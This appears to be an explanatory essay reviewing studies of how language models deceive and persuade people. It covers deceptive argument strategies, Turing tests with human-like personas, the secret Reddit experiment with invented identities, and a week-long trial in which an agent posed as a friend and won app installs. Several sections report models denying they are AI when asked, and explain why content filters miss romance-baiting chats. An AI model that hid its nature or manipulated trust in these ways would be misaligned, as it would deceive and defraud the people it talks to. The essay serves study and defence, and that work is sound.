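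People's judgement offered little protection. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that whether participants felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (MIT Media Lab, 2025) found in a trial that a chatbot's deceptive reasoning could persuade people more than accurate reasoning.

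After Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot had misled them and had a second chatbot rebut its false claims, participants believed the conspiracy less than they had before the experiment. Another of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. But a fraudster would choose a more compliant model and would not correct the false claims afterwards.

### Which false arguments work, and on whom

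Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, tried to separate the techniques that models use to mislead. They collected 3,360 deceptive messages by models from four families (Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek) and sorted the techniques into eight strategies:

- inventing facts or selecting them misleadingly, which they call information manipulation;
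- keeping a claim vague and demanding that others disprove it, or uncertainty exploitation;
- using faulty logic;
- diverting attention from the main issue;
- appealing to emotion;
- appealing to what most people supposedly think or do;
- framing the issue with loaded words;
- inventing or misusing expert authority.

The researchers then had 602 people read short arguments about ten topics, such as self-driving cars and lab-grown meat, and rate their agreement before and after each one. Most participants read arguments that used a single strategy. A control group read arguments that used only facts, and another group read arguments that combined three strategies.

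Information manipulation was the most effective strategy against people who disagreed with the message, moving them towards it in 70% of cases. Uncertainty exploitation did so in 57%. Only these two strategies produced significantly larger shifts than the factual arguments. Misuse of authority, one of the others, succeeded in 40% of cases. Success rates were much lower when participants already agreed with the message, partly because someone near the top of a seven-point scale has little room to move up.

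People were more vulnerable to arguments against their existing view if they knew little about the topic or scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Topic knowledge gave the most protection against the two strongest strategies, while cognitive reflection helped particularly against diversion and loaded framing. General trust in AI made no significant difference. Caring about a topic had no overall effect either, although people who cared less seemed more open to emotional appeals and loaded framing.

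People are probably harder to sway on subjects that matter to them than they were in this experiment. The researchers deliberately chose topics on which many people were neutral, including acceptable risks for missions to Mars. Few participants would have had firm views or much knowledge to draw on.

Interviews with ten other people suggest that spotting a false detail may not be enough to prevent persuasion, because people can judge the overall story separately from the evidence offered for it. One thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but still found the situation plausible without the numbers. Another doubted that the figures were real but still went from strongly opposing a ban on petrol cars to being neutral.

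These were all one-way messages, so the success rates do not show how the strategies would perform in conversation. Someone who doubts a figure could ask a chatbot where it came from. An honest answer would expose the deception, but the chatbot could invent a source instead.

### From belief to action

A fraudster who changes a victim's opinion gains nothing unless the victim also acts, for example by sending money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes in opinion and action go together. In the study, 14,779 British adults talked to models about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage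 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

Telling the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of eight for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A combination of strategies, including asking people to plan when they would act and building up from small commitments, raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points. All eight strategies fell within this fairly narrow range, and with so few to compare, a weak link between changing opinions and getting signatures could have gone unnoticed. Still, although the number of facts a chatbot supplies matters a lot for opinions, it is a poor guide to whether the chatbot could get someone to act.

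A chatbot's warmth may be an equally poor predictor of what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

Models can nevertheless persuade people to give small sums. In the contest with professional fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence. Chatbots can also influence purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), between 22% and 61% of people chose a sponsored book, depending on the condition, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

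The petitions and the charity were genuine, so these figures measure persuasion to act, not deception. The quiz by Liu and colleagues is closer to fraud because people who accepted a false answer lost money. Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. False arguments had little effect on the posts, even though they had changed what participants believed. No participant in either experiment was asked to risk savings or hand over a password, and the deceiver had only one session to earn trust.

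## Whether people can tell a machine from a person

A deceiver who uses a machine to pose as a person gains nothing if the victim notices. Researchers use the Turing test to measure directly how often people mistake a program for a person. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and then decides whether the partner is a human or a machine. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a way to judge whether machines can think, though philosophers still dispute its value as a test of intelligence.

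### A 1960s script against language models

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, recruited 500 people online, a fifth of them as human partners and the rest as judges. Each judge chatted for five minutes with GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword-matching program, provides a comparison with scripted bots. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of chats, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. They recognised real people as human only 67% of the time.

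The result for GPT-4 is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The judges were probably not just guessing, because they usually recognised ELIZA as a machine, and those who decided that GPT-4 was human reported an average confidence of 73%.

A judge who sees one partner at a time can catch every machine by calling everyone a machine. The same researchers prevented this in a harder version of the test, released in 2025 and published as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, and had to pick the human. Judges who cannot tell the two apart will pick the machine half the time. In earlier tests of this kind with older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

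The researchers ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 students and 158 online workers, then 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 other online workers. They gave some of the models the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. The rest got little more than an instruction to convince the judge they were human.

| How often judges picked the machine as the human | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
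|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human in nearly three games out of four. A machine can seem more human than a real person because judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and the persona fitted their idea of a person better than many real people did. Nobody had told the real people to play a role, and Jones and Bergen suggest they might have matched the model if they too had acted the slangy 19-year-old.

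Without the persona, GPT-4.5's overall share fell from 73% to 36%. GPT-4o, which had no persona, did no better than ELIZA, a script from the 1960s, so a language model does not automatically have an advantage over a script in a short chat. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an earlier exploratory study by the same pair, found that GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions.

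ELIZA's results were partly luck, though. Several judges picked it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. The typical five-minute conversation also had only eight messages, so the script had few chances to go wrong.

A Finnish experiment suggests that deceivers now need less skill at writing personas, because a language model can write one that helps a chatbot pass as human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. But Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their Turing test to a language model and had it write the persona, adding only a requirement that answers be about as long as the human's. ChatGPT 5.2 passed using that persona.

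### Longer chats and newer models

Five minutes is short compared with a fraud that lasts for weeks. The 15-minute games had 22 messages per conversation, nearly three times as many as the five-minute games, and judges still could not reliably pick the human over GPT-5 or Llama with a persona. The extra time may have helped them a little. Among online workers, Llama's share fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%, although either drop could be chance. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but this is weak evidence about the effect of time because the model changed as well.

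The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Each of the 36 judges put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and compared the two answers. The researchers had expected the model to fail because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

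The experiment had so few judges that it could have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine. Judges also did less questioning than the length of the games suggests, because they asked only about five questions on average and spent part of the time answering other people's. Nobody in any of these tests talked to the machine for days, so the tests cannot show whether a persona would remain convincing for that long.

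### What judges look for

Judges in the three-party test mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the flow of the conversation or the partner's writing style, such as a typo or a casual phrase.

Style is a poor cue because a persona changes it. In Finland, 16 judges cited colloquial language 23 times as a reason for a verdict, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. The mistake is understandable because, as Segersven and Henttonen note, language was the most reliable way to catch impostors in earlier experiments where people posed as members of a group they did not belong to. But language models are trained on a great deal of the slang that a human outsider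 struggles to pick up.

In the three-party test, judges tended to be right when they based their verdict on how a partner handled questions, such as whether it always answered with another question. They also did well when they picked as human the partner who didn't know something any AI should know. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the partner to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

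Useful cues can also stop working. In the 2024 test, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. In the later test, such questions were among the least effective, perhaps because models are trained on so much writing about love and weather. Finnish judges who looked for signs of a personal history, such as memories or tastes, did slightly better than chance, but they were less confident in their final verdicts than other judges. Models may still do poorly on questions about experience in a narrow field. Segersven and Henttonen cite a test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

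People who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no better at telling the two apart in any of Jones and Bergen's experiments. Students did better than online workers with almost every kind of question, possibly because they could ask the human partner about their shared campus. Even so, most of them picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student.

Software can find differences that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party test. GPTZero, a commercial detector that analyzes statistical patterns in text, picked the human in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the original human judges. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the machine had no persona but only 59% when the machine had one, so personas could fool it as they do people. GPTZero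 remained accurate when the machine had a persona.

A dating site or messaging service would usually have to judge each conversation on its own, without a human one to compare it with. GPTZero was 77% accurate on single conversations. If most of a site's users are real people, that error rate would probably lead the site to mistake many of them for machines.

### People who are not on guard

The usual objection to Turing tests is that the judges know a machine may be present and their only task is to look for it. People who meet a stranger online normally assume the stranger is a person, as Levine's truth-default theory would predict. Jones and Bergen therefore think their results are probably a lower bound on how often machines could deceive people in ordinary life.

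In the 2024 test, suspicion led judges to mistake a third of the real people for machines. Less suspicious people would make that mistake less often but would also mistake more machines for people. General suspicion matters less in the three-party test because the judge has to call one partner human. Judges in that test still ask questions designed to expose a machine, which most people chatting with a stranger do not do.

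Even people who are trying to find out whether they are talking to an AI may not ask directly. *RealityTest* (2026) gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Another 37% did not test the partner's identity, although some participants in this group had misunderstood the task. Direct questions were rarest in scenarios involving deception. In the dating scenarios, people were probably afraid of offending a real match. Only 3% of replies tried to exploit a known weakness of AI systems, the approach that had worked best in the three-party test.

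Even asking directly is not a reliable way to identify an AI. In *RealityTest*, models given no instructions about disclosure admitted to being an AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. With a single instruction to conceal it, the rate was below 30% for every model.

However, in a representative British survey for the same study, 63% of people said they had at some time been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. Few mentioned fraud. The researchers attributed this to fraud being rarer, but the survey also could not count people who were deceived without ever suspecting it.

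Other features of the tests bias the results the opposite way. A judge loses nothing by being wrong and has to decide within minutes. Someone about to send money to an online friend has more reason to check and more ways to check, such as asking for a video call or showing the messages to a relative. Doubts can also come late. In a week-long texting experiment, some participants identified the machine only afterwards. The tests therefore probably understate how often a machine goes unnoticed in a casual exchange, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would stay undetected through weeks of contact with someone who has a lot to lose.

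### The Reddit experiment

One experiment did use people who had no reason to be on guard, because nobody had asked for their consent. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers contacted the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told members about it on 26 April 2025.

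According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the invented identities used in the AI-generated Reddit comments included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, while 4% cited formal credentials.

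These personas hid the fact that a machine was writing, and they also supplied false evidence for its argument, because readers have to take a stranger's account of an assault on trust.

The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of reply and reported the results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished summary. Replies from models that saw only the post earned deltas 17% of the time. The rate was 18% when the models also received the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as inferred from earlier posts, and 9% for a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas. Ordinary members' comments earned deltas 3% of the time. Tailoring replies to the writer made no visible difference, much as in the larger political experiments.

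The only evidence on whether anyone noticed is the researchers' own statement that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. That fits the Turing tests and *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), in which people who only read conversations took GPT-4 for a human more often than they did real people. But users who suspected a machine could have ignored the comment without telling anyone.

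The comparison with ordinary members is weaker than it looks. A language model chose each AI comment from 16 drafts and a researcher reviewed it before it was posted, while the human figure covers whatever members posted. The researchers also excluded posts that their writers later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. Members award deltas publicly in a forum that encourages them to do so, and nobody checked whether the changes of mind lasted. Most importantly, none of the accounts disclosed that it was a machine, so the experiment cannot show how much the pretence added to the persuasive effect of the arguments.

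Better data might have answered some of these points, but the ethics dispute cut the work short. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university first argued that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, it later said the results would not be published, and Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The researchers have stayed anonymous and withdrawn their summary.

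The released comments are not labelled by model or by which of the three groups they belonged to, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results. Members also asked how the researchers could know that the accounts replying to them were human. Nobody can properly repeat the experiment without deceiving more people who have not agreed to it. The archive is good evidence of what the accounts claimed to be, but the delta rates are best treated as unverified.

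### Posing as someone the victim knows

Imitating a real person to that person's friends should be harder than posing as an invented stranger, because the friends know how the person talks. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that drew on ten years of one researcher's messages and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. When they chatted with both the system and the researcher, 13 of the 20 correctly picked the researcher. In 10 separate rounds, judges compared the system with a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and they picked the system in 7. Both results could be due to chance. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which imitations built from a volunteer's private messages failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

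A cloned voice makes it easier to pass as someone the victim knows. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2025 that listeners judged an AI-generated copy of a voice to be the same speaker as the original about 80% of the time. They correctly identified AI-generated voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The study used recordings, whereas in a live call the machine must also respond naturally. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test of spoken dialogue that did not involve cloned voices, human judges were right 73% of the time. A short recorded plea in a relative's voice is therefore probably more convincing, for now, than a long phone conversation with a machine.

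## A week of texting with a machine posing as a friend

The Turing tests lasted two hours at most, and the judges had nothing to lose or give away. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial closer to real fraud. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with a trained human and a language-model agent, believing both were people. The trial imitated the middle stage of romance-baiting, when the con artist befriends the victim before mentioning money. On the last day, the human and the agent each asked the volunteer to install an app.

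### Two partners on WhatsApp

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers in and around an Indian university. Four took part in a pilot and ten others withdrew. The 22 who finished were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Participants texted each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day and could not use calls, voice notes, pictures or links.

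The human partners came from the same university and took part as one of their regular work duties, so that other work would not compete for their time. They had six hours of training over two days. Greenberg (2026) reports in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that the researchers called the human partner an expert in romance scams, but six hours of training suggests less expertise than that.

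The humans and the agent used similar personas and followed the same general plan, which the researchers had based on scammers' manuals and victims' chats. The agent posed as a freelance software engineer in Mumbai or a social media consultant in Delhi, whichever persona was of the opposite sex to the participant. Conversations began with food, work and childhood, became more personal as the week went on, and stayed platonic. On day four the agent pretended to be ill, which drew sympathy. On day five it mentioned helping a friend improve an app, to prepare participants for the request two days later.

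Unlike the people in the Reddit experiment, these participants had agreed to be in a study. An ethics board had approved hiding the machine from them. Staff checked the chats twice a day for signs of distress, and the researchers told everyone the truth at the end.

Gressel and colleagues attribute the ten withdrawals to lack of time or interest. If people who found the chats dull were more likely to leave, average trust in both partners would look too high. This would affect the comparison between the partners less, because everyone who finished rated both.

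### What the agent needed beyond a language model

An ordinary chatbot would not have passed as a friend for a week, because it waits for a message, answers instantly in polished paragraphs, and doesn't account for the time between exchanges, even when a night has passed. The researchers built a program to make up for these gaps, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly for summaries and management.

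The program kept summaries of earlier days alongside the most recent messages, so that the agent could, for example, ask on Wednesday about a job interview the participant had mentioned on Tuesday. The agent could also write first after a long silence, unless the participant had already signed off for the day. The program made the agent text at a human pace, with short messages, pauses and occasional typos, and kept it from starting conversations at night.

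In the persuasion experiments, models seemed to outperform champion debaters because they sent more information. The agent in this trial aimed for messages of only 10 to 30 words, so any advantage it had over the human partners had to come from something other than the amount of information.

### Trust after a week

Before learning that one partner was a machine, participants rated statements about each partner from 1 to 5. According to Greenberg, trust averaged 3.78 for the agent and 3.31 for the human.

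| Scale | What participants rated | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether the partner would want to listen and could keep a confidence | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Whether the chats left them more positive or less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises and turn up to a meeting | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Whether they felt able to trust the partner and share personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
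| Overall | Average of the scales above | 0.64 | 0.007 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people in general trusted both partners equally. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The paper labels its effect sizes *r*, which usually means a correlation, but the numbers match the average gap between the two partners divided by how much that gap varied across participants. Combining the overall figure with Greenberg's averages gives a gap of 0.47 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.80, so the agent's lead could be slight or fairly large.

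Testing four scales raises the chance that at least one gives a significant result by luck. A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by four. Emotional trust is then still significant, at 0.016, but connection is not, at 0.08. So the trial gives good evidence that people felt more listened to by the agent, and weaker evidence for the rest.

The weaker results may be due more to the questions than to the partners. A week of texting gives little reason to think that someone would or wouldn't turn up to a meeting. One statement on the online trust scale concerned whether people's opinions on WhatsApp are the same as in real life, and a participant's answer to that hardly depends on who they are texting.

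Participants also sent far more messages to the agent than to the human. Gressel and colleagues report that the agent received 70% to 80% of participants' messages, and Greenberg gives 80%. Their paper describes this as nearly twice as many as the human received, but those percentages amount to between 2.3 and 4 times as many.

The researchers interpret the message share as a sign of engagement, and it probably is, but it also partly reflects the agent's design. The agent was available whenever a participant wrote, broke its replies into bursts and tried to revive conversations that had gone quiet, all of which invite more messages. The extra contact could itself have raised trust. Because the trial compared an agent that could answer at any hour with a person who could not, it doesn't show whether the agent would still have led if both had been available for the same hours. This may not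 matter to a fraudster, who gets the extra availability by using the machine.

### The request to install an app

On day seven, 46% of participants (about 10 of 22) complied with the agent's request to download and try an app, compared with 18% (about 4 of 22) for the human partner. The paper calls the difference significant but reports no test of it.

Since every participant received both requests, the comparison calls for a paired test such as McNemar's. This test ignores anyone who treated the two partners alike, because they provide no evidence about which was more persuasive. Among the people who complied with only one partner, it calculates how likely a split at least as uneven would be if each person had been equally likely to comply with either. The test requires knowing how many people complied with both partners, which the percentages don't show.

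If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the agent, then six people complied with only the agent and nobody complied with only the human. Six flips of a fair coin all land the same way in 2 of 64 cases, so p is 0.031. If nobody complied with both, then 10 people complied with only the agent and four with only the human. Fourteen flips split at least that unevenly 18% of the time, so p is 0.18.

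| Complied with both | Agent only | Human only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.146 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.180 |

The result is significant in only one of the five cases. Some people install apps more readily than others, so the true overlap was probably higher than the one or two people expected by chance. But even with an overlap of three, the result would not reach the usual threshold for significance. The trial is too small to confirm the gap, though the gap is large enough to take seriously.

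The two partners also asked for different things, a problem that a bigger sample would not have fixed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the agent asked participants to try out and review a productivity app that its persona had supposedly helped to improve. Refusing a friend who asks for an opinion on his work feels ruder than ignoring a game recommendation. A productivity app may also have appealed more to people around a university.

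The researchers told Greenberg that they used different requests because two identical ones might have made participants suspicious. That justifies using two apps, but not always having the agent recommend the same one. If the agent had recommended the game to half of the participants and the human had recommended it to the rest, nobody would have received the same request twice and the difference between the apps would have cancelled out.

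Gressel and colleagues treat the installations as evidence that people complied because they trusted the agent. That is plausible, but they compare group averages, which cannot show whether the people who trusted the agent most were the ones who installed the app. Twelve of the 22 did not comply with the agent, although it had scored higher on trust. Some who did comply may have been doing a small favour for someone they merely liked.

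### How close this comes to fraud

Little was at stake in the request, and participants could reasonably assume that nothing bad would come of it. The app was a legitimate one from an official store, the partner had mentioned that the study was ending, and a university had introduced the two. These conditions helped both partners, so they do not explain the gap between them. But they do make 46% a poor guide to how many people would put savings into a fake investment, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge.

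The rule about daily contact also removed the stage at which many frauds fail. Most people ignore a text from an unknown number or stop replying after a few messages, but the participants had agreed to keep talking in return for payment. The trial therefore shows what an agent can do with someone who is already willing to chat, but not how often it could get a stranger to that point. A week is also too short to test an agent's memory very hard, since the real fraud can run for months and the persona's invented past keeps growing.

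It is harder to judge how real con artists would have compared with the agent. The researchers point out that their human partners lacked months of practice in manipulation and the desperation of people working under threat, so a fraud ring's workers might have done better. But the paper's interviews with scam insiders indicate that many of those workers are trafficking victims reading from scripts, often in a language they barely know. A worker who manages dozens of chats at once may also be less attentive than a university employee with a few hours of training. The trial shows that the agent could compete with an ordinary, briefly trained person, who may be comparable to the average scam worker but certainly not to the best.

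The researchers argue that a university sample makes the result more worrying, because such people know more about technology than typical victims. This is not clear, because frauds succeed against the few who respond rather than against typical people, and con artists drop anyone who seems doubtful. Jones and Bergen's experiments also found that knowing about language models did not help people spot one.

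Outsiders cannot easily check these results. Gressel and colleagues have withheld the agent's code because it could help fraudsters, and the *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (2026), which accompanies the paper, excludes the trust trial from the claims that independent evaluators could reproduce. Withholding the code is reasonable, but it means that the evidence comes from 22 people until another team builds its own agent and repeats the trial.

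### A good listener with an excuse ready

Participants described the agent as attentive. One wrote that it was "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say", and another called its company "almost addictive". Nobody seems to have praised it for being clever or well informed. Its breadth of knowledge was the most common reason people wondered whether it was human.

Someone who asks a follow-up question about your sister's wedding has had to remember it, care enough to ask, and set aside whatever else they were doing. People take this attention as a sign of goodwill because a person who doesn't care usually won't bother. An agent can show the same attention to everyone it talks to with almost no effort, so it no longer shows anything about the motives of the agent or whoever runs it. The human partners knew the same techniques and had working time set aside for the chats, but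 they presumably found some participants less interesting than others.

The agent also made mistakes that might have exposed it. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time. It then apologised for being forgetful that day, and participants accepted the apology. People often forget things, so the excuse was plausible to anyone who had not considered that they might be texting a machine that had lost part of its record.

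Phishing emails and scripted bots cannot produce an excuse like this. The excuse could even help the deception, because admitting a small fault makes a persona more believable.

One participant grew suspicious because the replies were so "nice and caring", and asked whether the partner was using AI to answer. The question still assumed that a man was on the other end, perhaps using a chatbot to write his replies. The agent replied that it was typing in between work projects. This reassured the participant, who went on to picture a programmer who worked from home and missed his parents. After learning the truth, the participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

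### Recognising the machine afterwards

According to Greenberg, only one participant concluded without help that a partner was an AI. Yet when the researchers told participants that one of their two partners was a machine, without saying which, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. If all 22 had been guessing, the chance of at least 20 being right would be about 1 in 16,500.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew something all along. They suggest that participants looked back at oddities they had explained away and now saw them as obvious signs. That description is convincing, but hindsight bias is the wrong name for it. The bias would make people overconfident about what they had noticed, but it would not help them correctly identify which partner was the machine. To choose correctly, they must have had evidence that distinguished the two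 partners but not used it earlier.

That fits Levine's truth-default theory, since participants had not seriously considered that they might be texting a machine. Once they did, a machine was a better explanation than forgetfulness for the week's small oddities. The agent had kept them from asking whether it was a machine, but it had not removed the evidence that it was.

The question was also easy, because participants knew that exactly one partner was a machine and they had a human to compare it with. The message revealing this described the AI as "designed to build trust", which was a hint, since most people had probably trusted one partner more than the other.

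Even so, the score is much better than the judges' score against GPT-4.5 in the three-party Turing tests. The comparison is rough because the models differed, but it suggests that a persona that holds up under five minutes of questioning may leave plenty of clues over a week, which people could find if they had a reason to look back.

This suggests that a timely warning might help, although the trial did not test one. Telling participants on day three that one of their partners might be a machine could have shown whether they would detect the deception while it was still going on. Outside a trial, the warning would have to be vaguer. A dating site can say that some accounts are fake, but it can't tell a user that exactly one of her two matches is, and a user who takes a vague warning seriously will suspect real people as well.

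### Asking the machine directly

The participant who asked about AI did something many people would think sensible. AI companies generally want their models to say they are AI when someone sincerely asks, so Gressel and colleagues tested how often models do so when the operator has told them to pose as human. They gave the trial's persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then put five questions or demands to each model, 20 times apiece. These ranged from asking whether it was a bot to telling it that deceiving people with AI is unethical and that it should admit to being an AI.

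None of the models admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts, so even occasional admissions are unlikely under those conditions. But the attempts repeated only five questions, so they reveal little about how the models would respond to others. *RealityTest*, which used more varied conversations, also found low admission rates.

The researchers reported the problem to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. Greenberg describes the results they had for newer models by July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted to being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when someone told them the deception was unethical and demanded an admission. When someone only asked whether they were an AI or a bot, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never did.

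There has been some progress, but it mainly helps people who are already nearly sure they are texting a machine. Someone getting to know a possible friend is unlikely to accuse him of unethical deception, and may not even ask whether he is real. A denial can also do more harm than silence, as it did for the participant who asked and ended up more convinced than before that the partner was real.

### Why content filters found nothing

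A company that offers a chatbot can also run its messages through a content filter, a program that flags harmful text. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation tool and Google's Perspective. Sending real victims' chats to outside companies would have been unethical, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues. Three experts checked 40% of these for realism. For comparison, the model wrote 250 tax scams, 250 online shopping scams and 250 ordinary chats. A dialogue counted as flagged if a filter flagged at least one of its messages.

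| Share of dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers count the true detection rate for romance-baiting as zero for all three filters. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues, but when the researchers examined the flagged messages, every one was harmless. In one case, the tool flagged a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The dialogues ran for seven days at 30 to 50 turns a day, so a false alarm on about one turn in every 1,000 to 1,700 would be enough to flag 18.8% of them.

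OpenAI's tool and Perspective were unlikely to do better, because they look mainly for abuse and other toxic language. They also missed every tax scam. Llama Guard is the more informative case, because it has categories that cover fraud and it worked well on the other scams. In those scams, the fraud is visible in the messages themselves. A fake tax official threatens the victim and demands payment within a few messages, and the shopping scams involved a fake overpayment and a request to send back the difference.

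The romance-baiting dialogues, like the trial, stopped before anyone asked for money. They consisted of flattery, sympathy, talk about the future and reminders to eat lunch, all of which a loving partner could send in the same words. The messages are deceptive because the sender does not exist and somebody plans to rob the recipient, but neither fact appears in the text. Making the filter more sensitive would not help, because it would also flag affection between real people.

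Gressel and colleagues recommend examining whole conversations instead of single messages for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to investment. This should work if one system sees the entire fraud. But in the frauds they studied, a human manager takes over from the junior workers once the victim is ready to invest. If an agent replaced only the junior workers, the company providing the model would see only a friendship that develops quickly and then stops.

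Unlike the filters, that company would still see the standing instructions that tell the model to pretend to be human and deny being a machine. These instructions are better evidence than anything in the chat, but they are not proof, because writers of games and interactive fiction also need characters who claim to be human.

Anthropic told Greenberg that the trial did not reflect its current safeguards. It said it had since added new fraud detection and a test for romance scams, in which Claude Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 97% of simulated conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers complete scams, including the request for money, and not the friendly stage alone.

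Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 partly supports their doubt. In Anthropic's usual tests of long conversations, another Claude model plays a user who tries to steer the conversation towards something harmful. If the romance-scam test works the same way, it differs from the trial in an important way, because a victim who chats about her day isn't steering towards anything. Anthropic also found that Opus 5's failures in several areas were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups or role-play, and posing as a software engineer from Mumbai is a kind of role-play.

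Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, tested a check designed specifically for relationships. They sent 110 requests to an agent running on Meta's Llama 3.2. Half came from people who wanted to manipulate someone, for example by keeping them emotionally hooked, and half from people who feared that someone was manipulating them. A second model scored each answer for tactics such as isolating a person or preparing to ask for money, and the program replaced answers that scored badly. No harmful answers remained, and the agent still helped the potential victims.

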